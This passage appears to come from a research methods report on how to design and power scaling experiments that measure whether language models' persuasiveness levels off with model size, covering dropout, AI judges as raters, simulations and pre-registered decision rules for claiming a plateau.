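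These precautions deal with a general rise or fall in persuasion over time, but they would not catch a change in the differences between models. For example, experienced participants might still respond to weak models but have learned to resist strong ones, which could flatten the top of the curve and look like a plateau. A scaling experiment should therefore randomise the order of model sizes, test whether the curve changes between the first and fourth conversation, and report the curve from first conversations separately. The first-conversation curve would use only a quarter of the data, so it could rule out only a large distortion.

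Dropout is another concern, because a small model that writes nonsense may drive away impatient participants. In two of the expert-persuader studies, dropout differed between conditions. The researchers calculated Lee bounds, which show how far the results could shift if the extra dropouts had been unusually easy or hard to persuade. Even after allowing for this shift, AI was more persuasive. A scaling experiment could calculate the same bounds for the bend.

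Repeated conversations can't make up for effects that fade. At a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points. If a bend shrinks by the same proportion, detecting it then with the same power would take about 46 times as many participants.

### Could AI judges replace people?

If a language model could predict attitude change accurately, large scaling experiments would cost almost nothing. Anthropic tried using models this way in 2024, but the models' scores did not correlate well with human ratings. Anthropic suggested that models might rate their own arguments too highly, agree too readily with whatever they read, or lack an adequate model of how people respond.

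More recent results are mixed. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared models with people in online discussions who had said whether a reply changed their view. Cohen's kappa for their agreement was between 0.079 and 0.178, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People responded more to new content and assertive language, while the models responded more to formatting and to how closely a reply matched the topic.

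AI judges do better at picking the more persuasive of two arguments. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), an AI judge matched the majority of human raters 72% of the time. This is slightly better than a typical person, since on average 65% of raters were in the majority. That is a fairer comparison than the 56% rate at which two people agreed with each other. *MA2P* (2026) found moderate agreement (weighted kappa of 0.549) between a small OpenAI model and two computer science students.

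*ToMAP* (2025) found an even higher figure, a kappa of 0.725, when people read conversations between two AI systems and guessed the final attitude that one of them reported. This shows that the simulated participant's stated attitude matched the dialogue, but it is not evidence that a human would have changed their mind.

Even a fairly accurate AI judge could get the shape of the curve wrong. If larger models produce neater formatting and the judge rewards it, its curve would keep rising after the effect on people had levelled off. If the judge gives every competent argument top marks, its curve would flatten too early. Collecting more AI ratings would make the curve look more precise without correcting its shape.

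AI judges are more useful when they describe the texts and people report their own attitudes. DiGiuseppe and Robison had a model compare pairs of transcripts to score how argumentative each participant was, with about 30 comparisons per transcript. In the UK experiments, GPT-4o's counts of fact-checkable claims correlated at 0.87 with counts by professional fact-checkers. A scaling experiment could use such counts to check whether persuasion and the amount of information level off at the same model size.

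### What the combined design could detect

To estimate the power of a design that combines these improvements, we assume 19,500 persuasive conversations, divided equally between the models. This is about the number of people who read AI messages in the 24-model experiment. We also assume that there are 100 issues, that every conversation contains new text, and that participants' first answers predict half the variation in their final answers. Finally, we assume that persuasion rises by 2.9 pp per tenfold increase in model size until it reaches a plateau, which starts at the same size on every issue.

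With 812 conversations per model, the error in one model's position on the curve is √(0.98² + (450 + 3.42²)/812), or 1.24 pp. Here 0.98 is the spread between models that is not due to size, 450 is half of 30², and 3.42 is the standard deviation between messages. With 6, 12 and 6 of the 24 models at the three sizes, the bend has a standard error of 2 × 1.24/√24, or 0.51 pp. If the bend varies between issues as much as the slope did, this rises to 0.52 pp. A plateau from 17 billion parameters produces a bend of 1.8 pp, or about 3.5 standard errors, which gives 93% power.

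| Models at each size (billions of parameters) | Flat from 17 billion | Flat from 72 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 24 evenly spaced from 1 to 300 | 54% | 23% |
| 6 at 1, 12 at 17, 6 at 300 | 93% | 42% |
| 3 at 1, 12 at 72, 9 at 300 | 42% | 75% |
| 6 each at 1, 17, 72 and 300 | 80% | 51% |
| 12 each at 1, 17, 72 and 300, with 39,000 conversations | 97% | 80% |

The even spread does worse here than in the calculation for 100 issues because the range is narrower and the curve rises less steeply before the plateau. With the same resources, the four-size design is much more likely to find either plateau. Using ten issues instead of 100 would lower the four-size design's power to 68% and 45% for the two plateaus.

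Only the largest design has about 80% power to detect each plateau. At four conversations per person, it needs fewer than 10,000 people plus a control group, compared with 25,982 people in the 24-model experiment. Obtaining 12 comparable models with 300 billion parameters would be harder than recruiting the participants. If models differ by 1.77 pp, the upper end of the published interval, even this design has only about 44% power to detect the later plateau.

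### Testing the design by simulation

These formulas leave out complications such as uneven model sizes, carry-over and curves that bend gradually. Researchers can account for these complications by simulating the whole experiment before collecting data.

1. Choose a true curve, for instance a straight line, a plateau from 17 billion, a plateau from 72 billion, or a floor followed by a slow, steady rise.
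2. Draw the models. Give each a random deviation from the curve with a standard deviation of 0.98 pp, then repeat with 1.77 pp. If a model's size is a guess, draw its true size from a plausible range but give the analysis only the guess.
3. Draw the issues, each with its own average effect and its own gain from size.
4. Draw the people and their answers before and after each conversation. Include lasting differences between people, some carry-over and some dropouts.
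5. Fit all the rival curves with the code intended for the real data, and record which one the decision rule selects.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 at least 1,000 times for every true curve, and count the correct choices.

With 1,000 runs, a power estimate of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The researchers can then test different models, add issues or change the number of conversations, and see which change raises power most for the money.

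The simulation must include a straight line as one of the true curves, because a rule that often detects plateaus may also detect them where none exist. Suppose the truth is a line, and the analysis chooses between a line and a curve with one extra parameter. If the analysis correctly accounts for shared readers and issues, picking the lower AIC would wrongly select the curve about 16% of the time. Picking the lower BIC, with a penalty based on 24 models, would do so about 7% of the time. The simulation must also include the floor, because curve fitting can misidentify it as a ceiling.

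### Decision rules for claiming a plateau

Researchers should register the candidate curves, possible breakpoints, assumed model sizes and decision rule before they see the data. If they test for a bend at both 17 and 72 billion parameters, they need to correct for running two tests. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the Holm correction for their groups of related hypotheses. With two tests, the smaller p-value must be below 2.5% to be significant. If it is, the larger one must be below 5%.

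A significant bend shows only that growth slowed. To claim a plateau, researchers also need an equivalence test on the slope above the breakpoint. The margin could be 1.2 pp per tenfold increase in size, about two fifths of the published slope.

The margin determines how large the experiment has to be. For 80% power when the true slope is zero, the margin must be at least 2.93 standard errors. In the largest design above, the 36 models with 17, 72 and 300 billion parameters give the upper slope a standard error of 0.41 pp per tenfold increase, so the smallest workable margin is 1.2 pp. If the curve goes flat only at 72 billion, the estimate relies on 24 models at two sizes and the standard error doubles to 0.82 pp. The margin would then have to be 2.4 pp, almost as large as the usual slope of 2.9 pp. The experiment would probably detect that bend, but it couldn't show that persuasion had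 stopped growing.

A rule with four possible conclusions would keep these cases apart.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Significant downward bend, and the 90% interval for the upper slope is within the margin | Plateau in the tested range |
| Significant downward bend, and the interval for the upper slope is above zero and extends past the margin | Slower growth |
| The 90% interval for the bend excludes every bend large enough to matter | Close to a straight line |
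| Anything else | Undecided |

Under this rule, weak data lead to "undecided", whereas the rule in the UK experiments counts them in favour of the straight line. The simulation can show in advance how often the result would be undecided.
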